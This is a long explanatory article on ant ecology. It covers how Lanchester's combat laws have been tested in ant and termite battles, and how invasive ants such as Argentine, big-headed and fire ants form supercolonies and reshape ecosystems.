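Ants with thin cuticles also diversified faster, meaning that their lineages gained species at a higher rate, net of extinctions. The link was statistically significant with four of six ways of estimating that rate and fell just short with the other two. Neither colony size nor worker size was linked to diversification. The colony sizes were mostly counts from single nests, which are too low for species whose colonies occupy several, so the study could have missed a weak link. A strong link is unlikely, because the researchers had data on 1,616 species.

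A fast-diversifying lineage isn't necessarily dominant in biomass or in its effects on other species. The researchers don't know why thin armour should lead to more species. Matte suggests in the University of Maryland's *Ant Societies Rose by Trading Individual Protection for Collective Power* (2025) that ants needing less nitrogen can move into poorer habitats. According to the article, nobody has yet tested whether termites followed a similar path.

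Thin armour could lead to large colonies, because the nitrogen it saves can go into more workers. Large colonies could also lead to thin armour, because workers that defend the nest together need less individual protection. The team tried to distinguish these possibilities with path analysis, which compares diagrams of possible causes and effects. Each diagram implies that certain traits will be unrelated once others are held constant. If the data show that those traits are still related, the diagram is probably wrong.

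The researchers compared four causal diagrams linking diet, armour and colony size in 172 species, and repeated the comparison on 200 versions of the ant family tree. The data ruled out two diagrams. In one of the remaining two, armour affects colony size, and in the other the effect runs the opposite way. The first consistently fitted better, but by less than the margin statisticians usually require to prefer one model over another.

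The analysis slightly favours thin armour as the cause of larger colonies, but it doesn't rule out the reverse. Path analysis can't detect the influence of a trait that nobody measured. These diagrams also couldn't represent a loop in which thinner armour and larger colonies reinforce each other, which Matte and his colleagues think is likely.

### The costs of size

Disease is a danger in a large colony because an infection has more ants to spread to. A thin cuticle may make this worse, because fungi that infect insects have to break through it. But a large colony also has more workers to fight an outbreak, and Matte and his colleagues cite evidence that larger colonies withstand infection better.

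Crowding can also lower output, because workers block one another in tunnels, on trails or around the larvae. In several bee species that nest in hollow stems, output per female is highest in groups of two or three, then levels off or falls, probably because the stem gets crowded.

A larger colony also has to search farther for food. If food is evenly spread and a colony ten times as large needs ten times the area, its foragers travel about 3.2 times as far, because distance grows with the square root of area. If the colony saves energy and needs only 5.6 times as much food, as an exponent of 3/4 implies, they travel only about 2.4 times as far.

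As a colony with one queen grows, it may eventually have more workers than it needs to tend her eggs. In a laboratory experiment, small fire ant colonies produced 50% more young per worker than colonies four times as large, but each colony had only one queen, so a shortage of eggs could explain the difference.

Larger colonies have longer coordination delays in some ways and shorter ones in others. Food and information have further to travel in a big nest, but a worker with something to hand over finds a free nestmate sooner. In one *Polybia* colony with only 14 females, foragers kept bringing loads much too big for the few builders and then waited a long time to hand them over. Their system works well in a colony of hundreds, but they apparently had no way to switch to a simpler one.

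## How ants fight and when numbers win

A large colony can send more workers into a fight than a small one, but the extra workers help only if they can reach the enemy. In experiments, ants and termites benefit from having more fighters, though less than the best-known theory of group fighting predicts.

The theory comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who in 1916 published equations for the casualties of two armies. The equations lead to two rules, now called the square law and the linear law. Under the square law, doubling a group's numbers makes it four times as strong, so a crowd of poor fighters can beat a few good ones. Under the linear law, doubling a group's numbers only doubles its strength.

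### Two kinds of fight

Suppose two groups of ants have $m$ and $n$ living members. Each ant in the first group kills opponents at a rate $a$, and each ant in the second at a rate $b$. If every ant can always reach an enemy, a group's losses depend on how many enemies it has and how good they are:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -bn \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = -am$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives $am\,dm = bn\,dn$. If the groups start with $m_0$ and $n_0$ ants, adding up the losses since then gives

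$$a(m_0^2 - m^2) = b(n_0^2 - n^2)$$

The difference between $am^2$ and $bn^2$ therefore stays the same throughout the fight, so the group that starts with the larger value still has ants left when the other has none. Under this square law, a group's strength is the ability of each ant multiplied by the square of the number of ants.

The linear law applies when ants fight one against one and the spare members of the larger group have to wait. The number of duels at any moment is then the size of the smaller group, $\min(m,n)$:

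$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -b\min(m,n) \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = -a\min(m,n)$$

Dividing gives $a\,dm = b\,dn$, and adding up the losses gives

$$a(m_0 - m) = b(n_0 - n)$$

Under this law, a group's strength is its members' fighting ability multiplied by their number. Lanchester's own equations for the law described armies that fire blindly into an area, where a smaller group is harder to hit. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* explains that these equations lead to the same condition for winning.

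The two laws can give opposite results. Here 100 ants fight a larger group, and each of the 100 is four times as strong as each opponent:

| Opponents | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Both groups die out together | The 100 win, with 50 left |
| 300 | The 300 win, with about 224 left | The 100 win, with 25 left |

When the 100 strong ants face 200 opponents in the open, two enemies attack each strong ant at once. The strong ants kill twice as many as they lose, but there are only half as many of them, so both groups shrink by the same percentage. In duels, each strong ant kills four opponents on average before she dies, so the strong group loses about 50 ants in killing all 200 opponents.

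### From armies to ants

In 1993 the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed that these laws could help explain how ants fight. On open ground, several ants can attack one enemy together, so numbers should matter most. In a tunnel, only the ants at the front can reach the enemy, so a few strong workers should be able to hold off many weak ones.

Army ants seemed to fit the square law. In *A show of force in the colonies*, O'Connell (1993) reported that up to 200,000 army ants may join a raid on nests that hold only a few thousand ants. Most of the ants at the front are small, and none is a particularly good fighter. Under the square law, a raiding party that large should also lose very few of its own ants.

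Slave-making ants steal young from colonies that outnumber them. Some release chemicals that resemble the defenders' alarm signals, which confuses the defenders and keeps them from ganging up on the raiders. The raiders have tougher armour and sharper jaws, so they can deal with the defenders one at a time. Franks and Partridge saw this as a way of turning a square-law fight into a linear-law one, where numbers matter less.

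Biologists later used the square law to explain why invasive ants tend to be smaller than related species, and why one leafcutter ant sends small workers to territorial battles instead of its large soldiers. Neither pattern is strong evidence for the law. A colony may have small or thinly armoured workers because they take few resources to raise, whether or not it fights much. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, pointed out that in some other species the large workers or soldiers are especially likely to fight. They said nobody had yet checked whether the laws correctly predicted casualties in any animal other than humans. Data from human wars generally failed to support the square law.

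### Jaws and guns

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons thought that numbers should matter less to animals that bite and sting than to soldiers with guns. They gave three reasons.

A gun can kill an enemy but can't stop a bullet, so in modern war, Lanchester wrote, "the enemy is prevented from killing you by your killing him first". Strong jaws help an ant both to kill and to avoid being killed, so each ant's ability should count for more than it does in Lanchester's equations.

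Animals that fight at close quarters must meet first. Ten ants looking for opponents in a dish will run into more of them when there are 100 than when there are 40, so a larger group exposes more of its own members to attack. Ten archers, by contrast, may hit as many people per minute in a crowd of 100 as in a crowd of 40.

The last reason is crowding. Two ants may kill an enemy much faster than one, but a tenth ant may hardly be able to reach it.

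To allow for the first two effects, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons added two exponents to the equations, $\lambda$ for individual ability and $\theta$ for numbers:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{b}{a^{\lambda-1}}\,m^{2-\theta}\,n$$

The equation for the other group is the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped and $m$ and $n$ swapped. If $\lambda$ is above 1, a group's own ability reduces its losses. If $\theta$ is below 2, having more members increases them. The first group wins if

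$$a^\lambda m_0^\theta > b^\lambda n_0^\theta$$

This is the square law when $\theta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the linear law when both equal 1. When $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, ability matters more than numbers, even when several ants can attack one opponent.

They modelled crowding separately, with a killing rate that levels off as the larger group's advantage grows. The table shows how many times as strong as an opponent each member of the smaller group must be to make the fight even. The crowding example assumes that attackers reach half their maximum killing rate when they outnumber the enemy three to one.

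| Model | Outnumbered 2 to 1 | Outnumbered 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 4 | 16 |
| Square law with crowding | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Linear law | 2 | 4 |
| $\theta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ | 1.4 | 2 |

When one group outnumbers the other four to one, the models differ by a factor of eight in how strong the smaller group's members need to be. Researchers can settle which model is right for a given insect by counting the dead, but not by arguing about jaws and guns.

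### Counting the dead

If two colonies supply workers of a fixed size, the ratio of their fighting abilities should stay the same from one fight to the next, so researchers can vary just the starting numbers. Under the linear law, the ratio of deaths on the two sides should be the same whether the fight starts at 10 against 10 or 10 against 40. Under the square law, the larger group should lose far fewer ants for each enemy it kills.

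In *An empirical test of Lanchester's square law* (2005), Plowes and Adams staged fights between groups of red fire ants at different numerical ratios and counted the casualties. The results didn't fit the square law. A group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, as the linear law predicts, even though the ants were free to gang up on one another.

Termites came closer to the square law. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (Clifton 2022) describes 27 battles between workers of *Nasutitermes corniger*, a tree-nesting species from Costa Rica whose wild colonies fight in the open. The researchers paired six colonies and put 50 workers at a time into a small dish, in ratios of 40 to 10, 25 to 25 and 10 to 40. They had painted the termites' abdomens to tell the colonies apart. In control dishes without enemies, at most two termites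 died in 12 hours, so the paint and the dish caused few of the deaths in the battles.

If the termites are equally good fighters, the square law predicts that a group of 40 will wipe out a group of 10 and lose only one or two termites, while the linear law predicts that it will lose ten. The larger group's advantage was disproportionate, but smaller than the square law predicts.

Videos of the battles suggested a different reason for the advantage. In Lanchester's model, each fighter kills at the same rate however many comrades it has, and the larger side gains because the smaller one keeps shrinking. But the termites killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby. This could happen, as Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had suggested, if one animal holds or distracts an opponent while another attacks it. So part of the termites' advantage seems to come from helping one another, which is closer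 to coordination than the effect in Lanchester's model.

Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, staged fights between two related ants from Tuscany. The native *Lasius paralienus* is slightly larger and better in duels. The invasive *Lasius neglectus* usually attacks first, and up to three of its workers may seize one opponent. The researchers never saw two native ants attack the same invader. They ran five fights at each of seven starting ratios and counted the survivors after five hours. These are the averages for five of the ratios:

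| Native ants at start | Invasive ants at start | Native survivors | Invasive survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.4 | 12.6 |

When there were 13 or fewer invaders, they lost at least two ants for each native they killed. With 15, they lost fewer ants than the natives did. Their average losses fell from 9.6 to 3.4 when their starting number rose from 13 to 14, a bigger drop than either law predicts. Five fights per ratio are too few to show that the drop is real, but numbers clearly mattered more at the bottom of the table than at the top.

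Both laws also assume that ants fight equally hard however many there are. Batchelor and Briffa found otherwise in red wood ants (*Fight tactics in wood ants*, 2011). Larger groups showed more aggression in total, but individual ants were most aggressive, and died faster, in the smallest groups. Losses were highest against opponents that were both numerous and large.

No casualty experiment has shown that the square law holds for an insect. The fire ants fit the linear law, the termites fell between the two laws, and the *Lasius* ants fit neither very well. But these fights involved at most a few dozen insects in a dish, and the results may not apply to battles with thousands of ants on each side. Santarlasci and colleagues' results suggest that the value of an extra ant can change with the odds, so a single exponent may not describe a whole battle.

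### Open ground and narrow spaces

Franks and Partridge's prediction about terrain has more support than the square law itself. In 2000 Terrence McGlynn found that ant species with small workers competed more successfully for food in the open than in confined spaces. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons objected that small and large ants may differ in how well they find food in confined spaces, so the result might have nothing to do with fighting.

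*Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* (Wills and Suarez, 2013) describes staged fights between fire ant colonies of equal total weight, some with many small workers and others with fewer large ones. Large workers suffered heavier losses in open arenas, where small ones attacked them together, than in tunnels. Losses among small workers didn't differ significantly between the two settings. In the field, traps below ground caught more large workers than traps on the surface, as the theory predicts, though large workers may go underground for other reasons.

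In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) first tested the idea in the video game *Age of Empires II* by having nine strong knights fight increasing numbers of weaker swordsmen. The knights could beat up to 50 swordsmen on a featureless map, and could beat 70 when water barriers forced the swordsmen through narrow gaps. The battles followed Lanchester's laws, although nobody had programmed those laws into the game.

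The researchers then pitted Australian meat ants against Argentine ants. Meat ants are almost four times as long as Argentine ants and nearly 40 times as heavy, according to ZME Science. Twenty meat ants faced between 5 and 200 Argentine ants in plastic containers, some with a bare floor and others with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. More meat ants died as the number of Argentine ants rose, but fewer died among the strips than on the bare floor.

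The meat ants won every battle, killing all their opponents within 24 hours. The experiment therefore shows that terrain changes how many ants the winning side loses, but not whether it can change which side wins. The victories fit poorly with a strict square law. To beat 200 opponents under that law, each of the 20 meat ants would have to be more than 100 times as strong as an Argentine ant. Either meat ants fight much better than would be expected from their weight, or numbers matter less than the law predicts.

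In nature the odds can be far worse for the larger ants. An average suburban yard can hold a few million Argentine ants, according to Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare*, and new workers keep replacing the dead, which Lanchester's basic equations don't account for. The article describes Argentine ants as a clear case of the square law, but they could also beat native ants under the linear law if their numerical advantage were large enough.

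Lymbery and colleagues suggest that invasive ants do well on disturbed land partly because people have cleared the undergrowth and debris, leaving open ground. Putting natural debris back might help larger native ants. That would be easy to try, but an experiment with wooden strips in a box can't show whether it would work against a whole colony.

A narrow entrance can also help ants defend food. In a laboratory test described in *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant*, Argentine ants had to go through a tube to reach food held by the native Mediterranean ant *Tapinoma nigerrimum*. They sent about seven and a half times as many workers as when there was no rival, but only one ant reached the food in five trials. The native ants reached food held by Argentine ants in every trial except one, in which the Argentine ants started with 100 workers, their highest number.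 The test didn't include an open arena for comparison, so the native ants might have won without the tube too.

In the wild, a weaver ant colony of up to 500,000 ants can spread over several trees. It defends this territory by guarding narrow points that intruders have to pass, such as the base of a trunk.

Termites build nests that are difficult terrain for attackers. *Driver Ants Invading a Termite Nest* (Schoning and Moffett, 2007) describes a raid in Nigeria by driver ants, a kind of African army ant, on the nest of a fungus-growing termite. The ants carried off several hundred thousand termites, probably more than 2.4 kilograms in dry weight. Such raids seem to be rare. Schoning and Moffett think one reason is that the nest is hard to enter and the termites defend it well. But driver ants also hunt mostly above ground, and their bodies differ from those of related ants that regularly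 destroy termite colonies underground.

### Venom and soldiers

Some ants have chemical weapons that make up for small size or low numbers. *Toxicity and utilization of chemical weapons* describes an experiment that put workers from four *Monomorium* species against varying numbers of Argentine ants. On average, 2% of *M. antarcticum* workers died, compared with almost 97% of *M. smithii*. The number of Argentine ants had no clear effect on deaths in any of the four species. Each species had only 24 trials, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but that effect would have been small compared with the difference between species.

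*Discovering Native Ant Species* reports that another *Monomorium*, *M. chinense*, killed about 80% of the fire ants within 36 hours in fights with ten ants on each side, even though the fire ants started nearly all the attacks. Another native ant, *Iridomyrmex anceps*, lost nearly 75% of its workers in fights of the same size, while only 15% of the fire ants died. Numbers can't explain the difference, since the sides were equal in both cases.

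Ants can also use venom without touching an enemy. *Crematogaster striatula*, an African tree ant, weighs about 1.2 milligrams and hunts termite soldiers that weigh about 21. *Paralyzing Action from a Distance in an Arboreal African Ant Species* describes workers calling nearby nestmates and then releasing venom that makes the termite collapse. Like a gun, this venom can disable an enemy at a distance and gives little protection to the ant using it, so the square law may suit such fights better than it suits biting. The casualty tests, however, have mostly involved close combat.

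Soldier castes also complicate the laws, because Lanchester assumed that all the fighters on one side were equally good. The marauder ant of tropical Asia has many small, weak workers and a few large, strong ones. Small workers rush to the front and hold an enemy by the limbs until a large worker, up to 500 times as heavy, arrives to kill it. Small workers take most of the losses, which harms the colony less than losing large ones. When marauder ant colonies fight each other, though, the large workers hang back, and the small ones pull one another apart for hours.

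Larger workers aren't always more dangerous. *The Effect of Diet and Opponent Size on Aggressive Interactions* found that in one-hour fights between five crazy ants and five fire ants, the size of the fire ants made no difference to the number of deaths on either side. Small fire ants joined the fighting more often than large ones, which may have made up for their size.

A termite soldier's value depends on the enemy. Soldiers of *Nasutitermes corniger* shoot a sticky fluid from their cone-shaped heads, but it works better against ants and vertebrates than against other termites. Clifton and her colleagues therefore used only workers, which fight with their jaws. In the wood-dwelling termites modelled in *Sharing the cost*, soldiers do most of the fighting when colonies meet. The model assumes that a colony's investment in soldiers is the most likely predictor of which colony wins. A battle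 between whole colonies, including their soldiers, could test that assumption.

### Choosing whether to fight

Ants often stop fighting early or avoid fighting altogether, whereas Lanchester's equations assume a fight to the death. Pfeiffer and Linsenmair watched the giant Bornean ant *Camponotus gigas* settle disputes between colonies through ritual contests, in which large workers box with their front legs. When the researchers provoked real wars between colonies, the ants soon went back to boxing. Against other *Camponotus* species, workers of all sizes fought violently.

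Honeypot ants of the American Southwest hold tournaments in which workers from rival colonies raise themselves on stiff legs and circle one another. Some ants seem to survey the crowd and start a retreat if their side is outnumbered. This lets a smaller colony avoid a battle it would probably lose. The larger colony may still raid it, eat its young and carry off the workers that store food in their swollen bodies.

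How hard an ant colony fights can depend more on what it could gain than on the size of its opponent. In *Brood as booty*, colonies fought harder when the other colony had relatively more young to steal, but not when it had relatively more workers. The review *Battles between ants* (2024) concludes that such changes in behaviour often make the predictions of Lanchester's laws wrong.

In *Arms races and the evolution of big fierce societies*, Boswell, Franks and Britton use a mathematical model to propose that an arms race led some colonies of *Dorylus*, the group that includes driver ants, to grow to as many as 20 million workers. Such a race doesn't require the square law, because larger colonies could win more often even if each extra worker added only her own strength.

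## What invasive ants do to ecosystems

People have accidentally carried ants all over the world, and some have wiped out native species where they settled. More than 200 ant species now have populations outside their native range (Angulo et al., 2022, *Economic costs of invasive alien ants worldwide*). The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists 19 of them as invasive. Five are among "100 of the world's worst invasive alien species", a list that covers every kind of organism: the Argentine ant, the red imported fire ant, the yellow crazy ant, the African big-headed ant and the little fire ant.

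Most of these five species can form colonies with many queens and little or no fighting between nests. But people also carried them to new places, and many arrived on disturbed land with few natural enemies, so good coordination is only one possible reason for their success.

### How an invasion works

Ants are easy to move by accident because they are small and many species will nest almost anywhere. Big-headed ants probably travel in untreated lumber, potted plants and machinery, according to *Savannah Ecology*, Mpala's description of research in Kenya. They were first recorded outside Africa in 1793, on Mauritius (*Life History of the Invasive Big-Headed Ant Pheidole megacephala*). Argentine ants come from the Paraná River basin in South America and probably spread with trade in the 1800s. *Potential Distribution of Linepithema humile* dates their first confirmed invasion to 1882, on Madeira,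 and reports that they now live in 36 countries on six continents.

Many invasive ants have several queens in each nest and spread by budding, in which queens and workers leave together. Even a potted plant can therefore hold everything a new colony needs. But budding is slow. Big-headed ants advance up to about 50 metres a year, and at that rate would take about 2,000 years to cover 100 kilometres. Species that spread this way depend mainly on people to carry them longer distances, as *The role of anthropogenic disturbance and invasion of yellow crazy ant* points out.

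Workers from different colonies of the same species usually fight. A supercolony is a network of many nests whose workers do not fight one another, so ants can move freely between nests and none die in fights with neighbouring nests. Yellow crazy ants naturally live this way, and their populations often cover hundreds of hectares, according to *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns*.

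Ants that arrive in a new country may also have left many of their parasites and diseases behind. They often find a supply of sugar in honeydew, which aphids, scale insects and other sap-sucking insects excrete. The ants protect these insects, which then multiply and produce more honeydew to feed more ants. Because the ants can live on sugar as well as prey, they can become much more common than prey alone would allow.

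### The Argentine ant supercolonies

Argentine ants from Europe, Japan and California don't attack one another. They recognize members of their colony by waxy chemicals on the body, which are similar in all three places. In *The scent of supercolonies*, Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009) identified these chemicals, made them in the laboratory and tested them on live ants.

The simplest explanation is that these ants belong to one colony that people have scattered. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* cites genetic research that traces the Argentine ant's supercolonies worldwide to at least seven introductions outside its native range. The main ones in Europe, Japan and California probably came from the same first introduction, and later shipments spread their descendants.

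Argentine ants still fight ants from other supercolonies. Two supercolonies meet at Elim, in the Western Cape of South Africa, and *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* reports that their workers attacked each other. Past fights make ants at such borders quicker to attack than ants that have never met an enemy. They also attack winged ants from the other side, which limits interbreeding between neighbouring supercolonies.

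A common origin doesn't explain how any colony became so large. One hypothesis is a genetic bottleneck. A few founding ants carry only some of their species' genetic variety, so their descendants smell much alike. Workers therefore accept ants from other nests, whom they would have recognized as strangers in their native range. *Inferring polydomy* attributes a version of this idea to Giraud and colleagues.

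Colonies can also merge. *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants* describes an experiment by Vasquez and Silverman in which hostile Argentine ant colonies could reach each other freely. Some pairs merged, while in others one colony wiped out the other. Merging was more likely if the colonies had similar genes and scents.

The main rival hypothesis is that natural selection produced supercolonies before people moved the ants. *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants* proposes this for *Lasius neglectus*, the invader in the Tuscan fights described earlier. In its native range in western Asia, nests probably began taking back some of their newly mated queens and spreading by budding. The ants then came to rely on recognition scents that vary less between families. Selection may have favoured whichever scent was already common, because an ant with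 a rare scent has more enemies. After that, human transport and escape from parasites would have been enough to produce today's huge supercolonies. But nobody has found the native, non-invasive population of *L. neglectus* that this history implies.

Tawny crazy ants offer some evidence that selection in the native range favored tolerance between nests. In *Ritualized aggressive behavior reveals distinct social structures*, nests that tolerated each other were more common at roadside sites in Uruguay, most of them heavily disturbed, than at sites in Argentina. If floods or digging break up a colony with many queens, each piece can keep breeding, and the pieces don't lose workers fighting each other as they recover. The sites also differed in other ways, though, so disturbance may not explain the pattern.

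Another hypothesis was that ants from different colonies began to smell alike because they ate the same new prey. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* tested this by giving rival supercolonies of Argentine ants the same food. In the field, no diet significantly reduced their aggression, so eating the same prey probably isn't why the colonies began to smell alike.

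The bottleneck and selection hypotheses could both be partly right. Selection better explains why some species can form supercolonies. The bottleneck helps explain why supercolonies abroad, which began with a small number of founders, have so few rivals of their own species.

### Red crabs on Christmas Island

Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, has a rainforest full of red land crabs, which eat seedlings and fallen leaves. People introduced both yellow crazy ants and scale insects to the island, and the ants formed dense supercolonies by feeding on the scale insects' honeydew. *Secondary invasion* reports that the ants kill every red crab within a supercolony. Without the crabs, different seedlings survive and leaf litter breaks down differently.

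The loss of the crabs also let in another invader, the giant African land snail. Green and colleagues modelled seven years of records of the snails' spread and found that invasion was 253 times as likely in ant supercolonies. The snails didn't invade at all where the crabs were still abundant. The exact ratio is therefore not very meaningful, because it compares the supercolonies with places where invasion hardly ever happened. The researchers also didn't choose at random where the ants would form supercolonies. Still, crabs prey on the snails, which is a plausible reason for such a large difference.

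### Lions in Kenya

Whistling-thorn trees house native acacia ants in hollow thorns and feed them nectar. In return, the ants bite elephants that try to eat the tree, even climbing inside the elephants' trunks. Big-headed ants arrived at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya between 2002 and 2005, according to Science News' *How an invasive ant changed a lion’s dinner menu*. They kill the acacia ants and eat their young, but they live underground and don't defend the trees. Riginos, Karande and colleagues had already linked the invasion to more elephant damage in *Disruption of a protective ant-plant mutualism by an invasive ant*. Science News reports a five- to sevenfold increase.

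Douglas Kamaru and colleagues traced the effects of invasive big-headed ants up to lions in a study published in *Science* in 2024. According to Popular Science's *Invasive ants leave lions scrambling for prey on the savannah*, they set up 12 large plots, half of them in areas with big-headed ants. Electric fences kept elephants and giraffes out of half of the plots. After three years, visibility in the unfenced plots was 2.67 times as high in areas with big-headed ants as in areas without them. In the fenced plots, the ants made no significant difference to visibility. The invasion therefore seems to open up the savanna by exposing the trees to large animals, not by killing them directly.

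Lions hunt zebras by ambush, so they need cover. The researchers put GPS collars on six lionesses from different prides and documented 55 zebra kills. Kills were 2.87 times as common in areas without big-headed ants.

The lions still found enough food, and their numbers stayed about the same. In the conservancy's records, zebras fell from 67% of observed lion kills in 2003 to 42% in 2020, while buffalo rose from none to 42%. The link between the ants and the buffalo kills is the weakest part of the evidence. Todd Palmer, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that it is only a correlation. Other things may have changed over those 17 years, and nobody knows why the lions chose buffalo, which are more dangerous to hunt than zebras.

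The fences provide the strongest evidence, because they separate the effect of the ants from that of the elephants. The evidence linking the ants to zebra kills is moderately strong, because the team measured the link directly but couldn't control which hunting grounds had big-headed ants.

### Fire ants and the cost of invasions

The red imported fire ant also comes from the Paraná basin. It has reached about 20 countries and regions in the Americas, Asia, Oceania and Europe, according to *Genetic Structure Analyses of Red Imported Fire Ants in Zhejiang*. In mainland China, where biologists first detected it in 2004, it had invaded more than 700 counties by June 2025. In 2023 Mattia Menchetti and colleagues reported Europe's first known established population, 88 nests near Syracuse, in Sicily.

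Australia has been trying to eradicate fire ants since they were discovered in Brisbane in 2001, but it keeps finding more. In late September 2026, inspectors found some at a freight centre in Enfield, a suburb of Sydney. The Queenslander's *Lockdown called after super pest found in city facility* (2026) reports that these ants had probably come from overseas in a shipping container and had no link to the Queensland outbreak. New South Wales restricted the movement of soil, turf, mulch, potted plants and heavy equipment within two kilometres of the site. By late October, nine sniffer dogs and 60 people had found no more ants.

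In November officials destroyed a nest at an industrial site in Auburn, also in Sydney, then found that the infestation was wider. It included the first colony with multiple queens detected in the state, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026). Such colonies, which depend on the supergene described earlier, are harder to eradicate and can quickly start new nests nearby. Experts think the Auburn ants came from a different source than the Enfield ones and may have been there for up to a year.

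The Invasive Species Council, an Australian campaign group, says fire ants could cost the country up to 2 billion Australian dollars a year. The Australian Herald's *Invasive fire ants could cause 33 deaths a year in Australia* (2026) reports a think tank's projection of more than 30 deaths a year. Both figures are for a scenario in which the ants spread widely.

The best-known global estimate has a similar problem. Angulo and colleagues added up the reported costs of invasive ants and got 51.93 billion US dollars, at 2017 prices. Only 10.95 billion of this was for costs actually incurred, between 1930 and 2021. The other 40.98 billion was for predicted costs, some as far ahead as 2084. The total includes fire ant damage on Pacific islands that the ants haven't reached.

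Many of the predictions rely on a few local studies. For example, researchers have used fire ant costs from Texas to estimate costs in other American states and in Australia. The United States and Australia make up 98% of the global total. The database has no costs from Africa, so the total doesn't include the damage to Kenya's savanna.

Angulo and colleagues think their total is probably a gross underestimate. On average, 78% of the countries that an ant species had invaded had no reported costs. In the countries that did report some, they estimate that costs were recorded for an average of 56% of invaded locations. That figure varied widely between species and was under 20% for seven of the 12. It exceeded 100% for some species because costs had been recorded in places where the ants were later eradicated. With so many gaps in the data, the global total is better evidence that the costs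 run to billions than of their exact size.

About 1.7 billion dollars of management spending went to dealing with ants that had already invaded, compared with 89 million for prevention and early detection.

### How invasions end

Argentine ants have died out in many parts of New Zealand without anyone trying to kill them. Meghan Cooling and colleagues returned to 150 sites where the ants had lived and found them gone from 40%. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* adds that many of the surviving populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two. Populations lasted about 14 years on average, and native ants seemed to recover afterwards. Officials had expected the invasion to cost New Zealand up to 68 million dollars a year, according to *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011).

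Nobody knows why the populations collapsed. Philip Lester, one of the researchers, told RNZ (2011) that he suspected disease or parasites. New Zealand's Argentine ants probably all came from one nest in Australia, so they are genetically similar, and an infection that kills some of them might kill most of them. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don’t last in New Zealand* notes the irony that researchers had credited this genetic similarity for the species' success. Nests that exchange workers may also spread an infection faster.

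Climate may affect how long populations last. Argentine ants prefer subtropical and Mediterranean climates and do badly in cold, very dry or humid places. In New Zealand, they survived longer in warmer areas, according to Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand*. But Lester doubted that climate caused the collapses, because much of the country suits the ants.

Argentine ants may also run out of prey. They feed higher on the food chain when they first invade a place than they do years later, which suggests they eat many of the animals there and then have to live on other food. This evidence doesn't come from the New Zealand populations that collapsed, though, and a change of diet isn't necessarily fatal.

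Kenya's big-headed ants also died out in some places in late 2023 and early 2024, apparently because of heavy rain, and native ants moved back into the surviving trees. Mpala says researchers are studying whether poisoned bait could kill the remaining invaders after rain. Recovery may come too late for some groves, because elephants can knock down hundreds of trees within 10 to 20 years of an invasion.

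On Christmas Island, Parks Australia has tried to cut off the ants' sugar supply. In late 2016 it began releasing a tiny Malaysian wasp that lays its eggs in one of the main honeydew-producing scale insects. The wasp doesn't attack ants, so the method can work only if the supercolonies depend on honeydew.

Eradication works best on small populations. Australia eradicated a small fire ant colony in Sydney, and New Zealand has also eradicated fire ants. *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore* reports that yellow crazy ants are now gone from Lismore, a city in New South Wales, but that an attempt to eradicate Argentine ants from the state after their discovery in the 1950s failed.

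A few surviving nests can restart an invasion, so it is hard to be sure that an eradication has worked. The Lismore team calculated how likely their searches were to find any remaining ants. If each search has a 70% chance of finding a surviving nest, three independent searches would all miss it only 2.7% of the time, so finding nothing three times is good evidence that the ants are gone. In many other places where people have tried to eradicate yellow crazy ants since 2004, nobody knows whether they succeeded.

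*First Test of a Potential Biological Control Agent of Argentine ants* says that insecticides work only locally and usually need repeating, and that ants often come back even after a successful eradication. Researchers have tried alternatives such as hot water and natural compounds, but none is in wide use.

### Colony organization, trade and disturbed land

These ants needed human transport to spread between continents, because they couldn't have crossed an ocean by budding. Transport alone doesn't explain why they are destructive, since only 19 of the more than 200 ant species that have settled abroad are on the invasive list.

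Disturbed land also helps invasive ants, though it's hard to tell how much. In forests on the Japanese island of Okinawa, exotic ants were common beside roads that were 5 to 15 years old. Few lived beyond the immediate edge of 25-year-old roads, probably because regrown plants had made the ground cooler and moister. *Resilience of native ant community against invasion of exotic ants* compared different roads instead of following the same ones for decades, but the pattern suggests many invaders become less common as a forest recovers. Clearing land can also harm native ants that would otherwise resist an invasion.

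People also tend to bring ants to disturbed places, such as ports, farms and gardens, so invasive ants would be common there even if the disturbance gave them no advantage. Some go on to invade wilder places. In Kenya, big-headed ants usually spread from disturbed areas, but they have done great damage in the surrounding savanna. Yellow crazy ants took over rainforest on Christmas Island.

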